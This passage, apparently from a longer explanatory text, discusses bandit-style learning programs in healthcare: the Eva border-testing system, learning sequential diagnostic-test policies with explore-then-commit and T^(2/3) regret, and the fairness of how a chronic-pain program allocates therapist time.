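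Eva also could never finish exploring, because infection rates can change within two weeks. A test-then-commit rule would have been useless at the Greek border, because its test results would have been out of date soon after the program committed to them. By contrast, what makes back pain better probably changes little over three years, so old data stay useful and a program can explore less as they build up.

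### Learning which diagnostic tests to order

Doctors often order several tests for one patient, and each result affects whether the next is worth its cost. Gout is an example. A special kind of CT scan is very accurate but expensive, and cheaper laboratory tests can partly predict what it will show. Chen and Al Kontar (2025), in *Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies*, study how a program could learn from a stream of patients when to order another test and when to stop. The reward for each patient is

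value of the final decision − total cost of the tests ordered

Skipped tests leave gaps in the data. If the program diagnoses gout from a blood test and skips the scan, it saves money but gets no evidence of whether the diagnosis was right. It can learn whether stopping early was the right choice only from patients who have the further tests. In an ordinary bandit problem, by contrast, every patient who gets the option that looks best adds to the data about that option.

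The gaps can also bias a program's estimates. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have an abnormal blood test, and gout affects 60% of them and 5% of the other 800, or 16% of all patients. If doctors scan only the first group, 60% of scans will show gout. A program can correct for this by analysing the two groups separately, but only if some patients with normal blood tests have also been scanned.

Chen and Al Kontar prove that, in the worst case, regret must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), where T is the number of patients. In standard problems with several decisions per patient, the best methods achieve √T. Ignoring constants, T^(2/3) is 100 for 1,000 patients and 10,000 for a million, while √T is about 32 and 1,000.

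An explore-then-commit rule matches the T^(2/3) rate, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose the program gives the first m patients every test, at an extra cost of one unit each. Its remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m and affects about T later patients, so the total loss is roughly

m + T/√m

This is smallest when m = (T/2)^(2/3). With 1,000 patients, about 63 (6.3%) should have every test, compared with about 6,300 (0.63%) of a million. As in the example with two drugs, a small clinic has to use a larger share of its patients for learning.

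The theory assumes that tests are never wrong, that the full set of tests always identifies the best decision, and that the patient population does not change. Chen and Al Kontar checked it only in simulations. Still, the result supports a practical arrangement in which a hospital tests one group of patients thoroughly, learns a policy from their complete records and then uses it for everyone else. The first group bears the cost and discomfort of the extra tests, but it also gets the most complete diagnoses.

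### Who waits while the program learns

The pain program's designers expected early patients to get more long calls than later patients, because the program would start close to standard care. This protected the people who enrolled first but left less therapist time for people on the waiting list, who were not in the trial and had not agreed to it. Starting with mostly automated sessions would have shifted the risk to the enrolled patients, some of whom might have lost a week or two of a ten-week course before the program moved them to a therapist.

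Simulations for the 2016 protocol predicted that the program would achieve 93% of the benefit of standard therapy, measured in steps, with 44% of the therapist time. With 100 therapist hours, a clinic could give ten patients the standard ten one-hour sessions or treat nearly 23 under the program. Each patient would gain slightly less, but the total benefit would more than double. A limit that forbids any shortfall below standard care would rule out the program if the comparison included only enrolled patients. If it also included the 13 people who would otherwise get no therapy, the program would be far above the baseline.

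Maximising total benefit can still be unfair to people who are hard to help. In the University of Michigan's *AI could help patients with chronic pain avoid opioids*, Piette argues for not "expending scarce resources with patients who don't benefit from them". But a program can only estimate who benefits, and two bad weeks may make a patient seem unlikely to. Even with perfect estimates, someone in severe pain may gain less from an hour of therapy than someone with a milder problem. The health service should decide whether the hour goes to the person who would gain most or the one who suffers most, but the reward function encodes a choice even if nobody has discussed it.

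Officials may be unwilling to make such choices explicit. When Eva's designers planned how to transport samples to laboratories, policymakers were reluctant or unable to put a monetary value on detecting one more infection. The designers instead showed them several possible networks, with how many infections each would detect and how many delivery routes it needed, and let them choose. A clinic could do the same with therapist hours and waiting times.

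It could also reserve enough hours for patients who are getting worse, as the pain trial's safety rules were meant to do, and let the program experiment only with the rest. But a clinic with a long waiting list may have no hours left. It would then never learn which patients do equally well with a short call, and it would keep giving everyone the long calls that lengthen the list.
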